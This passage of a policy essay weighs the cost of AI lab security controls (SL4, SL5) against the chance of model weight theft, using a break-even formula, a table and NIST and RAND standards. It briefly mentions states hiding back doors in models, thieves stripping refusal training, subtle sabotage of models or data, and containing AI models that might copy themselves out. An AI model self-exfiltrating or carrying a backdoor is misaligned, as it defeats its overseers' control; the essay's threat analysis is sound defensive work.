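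Nevo explains why companies and the public can reach different answers. A company suffers only part of the harm from a theft or a sabotaged model. If a foreign state hides a back door in a model for use in a war, the company's peacetime profits don't fall. A company that spends heavily on security also gives an advantage to competitors that don't.

Aschenbrenner is concerned with the national lead over China, and his argument depends on theft being close to certain without controls. If it is, the argument doesn't require a long lead. A 10% slowdown lasting a year would set a lab back 1.2 months, so controls that always stopped the theft would be worthwhile whenever a theft would shorten the lead by more than that.

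The evidence that theft is likely is stronger for ideas than for weights. A jury convicted the former Google engineer of taking documents, and the researchers from Hacktron AI reached some of OpenAI's internal systems, including its shared code. In late October 2026 the security company Cathedral Systems said it had entered Slack channels where Anthropic's staff discussed sensitive model details. Anthropic said the exposed data included business contacts and basic account records. Nobody has reported a theft of weights in any of these cases, although a state that had stolen weights would have good reason to keep it secret.

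### A break-even calculation

The two positions can share one formula. A control that slows progress by a fraction *s* for *T* months costs *sT* months of lead. It prevents an expected loss equal to the fall in the probability of theft, *Δp*, times the lead *L* that a theft would cost. The control pays for itself when

*Δp × L > s × T*

A 5% slowdown for 12 months sets a lab back 0.6 months. If theft would erase a 6-month lead, a control that causes this slowdown is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of theft during that year by more than 10 percentage points, for example from 25% to below 15%. The table gives the required reduction for other cases.

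| Slowdown over 12 months | Lead it costs | 3 months at stake | 6 months at stake | 12 months at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 months | 20 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 10% | 1.2 months | 40 points | 20 points | 10 points |
| 25% | 3 months | 100 points | 50 points | 25 points |
| 50% | 6 months | Impossible | 100 points | 50 points |

If the lead is all that matters, strict security is therefore harder to justify when the lead is short. A 25% slowdown can be worthwhile only when the lead is long and theft is likely.

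A participant in the online discussion defined security at roughly the SL5 level as making a top-priority Chinese theft attempt 80–90% likely to fail over two years. Suppose that the chance of such an attempt is 50% and that it would certainly succeed against an unprotected lab. SL5 would then cut the chance of theft from 50% to between 5% and 10%, a fall of 40 to 45 points. With a 6-month lead, that would justify a slowdown of 10% to 11% over the two years. Another participant replied that neither RAND's measures nor any others would give that much protection. If SL5 only halved the attackers' chance of success, the chance of theft would fall by 25 points, which would justify a slowdown of about 6%.

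Few labs would start from no protection, though, so the reduction in the table has to come from the new control alone, on top of whatever the lab already does. AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, which uses RAND's attacker classes, counts more than 100 operations a year worldwide by the kind of attackers that SL4 should stop, each with about 100 people and up to $10 million. Moving from SL4 to SL5 helps only against rarer and much larger operations. SL4 may give a lab most of the reduction with much less disruption, and SL5 may become worthwhile only once a state makes the lab a top target.

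*L* also depends on what a thief takes. Stolen weights give a rival today's model but don't teach it how to train the next one, so stolen methods may help for longer. The forecast therefore grades security for weights and for algorithmic secrets separately. If most of a lab's lead comes from its methods, enclaves around the weights protect only part of that lead.

Rivals' security measures affect the left side of the formula. If a rival slows itself by a fraction *r*, the lab loses only *(s − r)T* months against it. American competitors could face the same rules, but Chinese developers mostly don't, since Multiplier's *Securing AI from exfiltration* notes that most of their known frontier models are open-weight and unprotected. They don't need to guard weights that anyone can download, although they may still guard their training methods.

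### Harms that a lead doesn't measure

The formula leaves out some of the strongest reasons for security. Someone who steals a model can remove the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. A terrorist group might then get the model's help with a biological weapon, and the harm would be the same whether the lab was six months ahead of its competitors or level with them.

Sabotage also matters when neither side has a lead. Thiergart argued that if China drew level, each side would have more reason to damage the other's systems, especially once AI did much of the research and a few lost weeks might be impossible to recover. Subtle tampering with a model or its data could go unnoticed for a long time. She also wanted isolation to contain AI models that might try to copy themselves out, though she doubted that any system could contain a superhuman one indefinitely. A lab that counts this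 containment as a benefit shouldn't attribute the whole slowdown to staff restrictions.

Other omissions make strict controls look better than they are. The slowdown is certain, but the probability of theft is a guess, so someone who wants a control can choose a guess that justifies it. Security may also slow safety research more than other work, because interpretability researchers need to work closely with the weights. If so, the lab would learn less about how its models work, and measuring the slowdown in months of lead would leave out that loss.

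### How shared rules change the sum

If every American lab accepted the same controls, none would lose ground to the others. The country would still lose 0.6 months to rivals abroad in the example, but it would gain much more protection than one lab can provide alone.

Suppose three labs have equally good models and each has a 30% chance of losing its weights in a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 66%. If one lab cuts its own risk to 5%, the chance falls only to 53%, because a thief can still go to the other two. If all three do, it falls to 14%. With a 6-month national lead, protecting one lab saves 0.7 months of the lead on average, and protecting all three saves 3.1 months. Real thefts wouldn't be independent, since an attacker who fails at one lab will probably try another, so a single weak lab would reduce the benefit of the others' security even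 more.

Companies' promises are a poor substitute for a rule that applies to all of them. AI Lab Watch warned that companies would probably abandon their plans for strong security because it is costly, and noted that all their safety policies explicitly allow this.

In 2026 several groups were drafting security requirements that could become common. That July, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft on AI data centres, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). It contains basic recommendations and carries out a request in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. For a workshop on the subject, NIST (2026) scheduled talks on the Task Force's SL5 standard and a RAND standard for SL3. The Task Force wrote its draft standard as an addition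 to NIST's existing catalogue of security controls, so that companies already using the catalogue could adopt it more easily.

NIST's guidance doesn't bind private companies unless a law or contract refers to it, so none of these documents yet puts the same burden on every lab. Nevo leaves open whether the government should require SL5, reward it or leave it voluntary. Thiergart suggested rewards such as cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations for labs that reach a given level. In the formula, a reward wouldn't reduce *s* for researchers inside the secured rooms, but a lab that got its data centre running a month sooner could recover some of the time they lose. Requiring only SL3 of every lab would restrict researchers much less than isolated networks do, while still improving security at the least protected lab.
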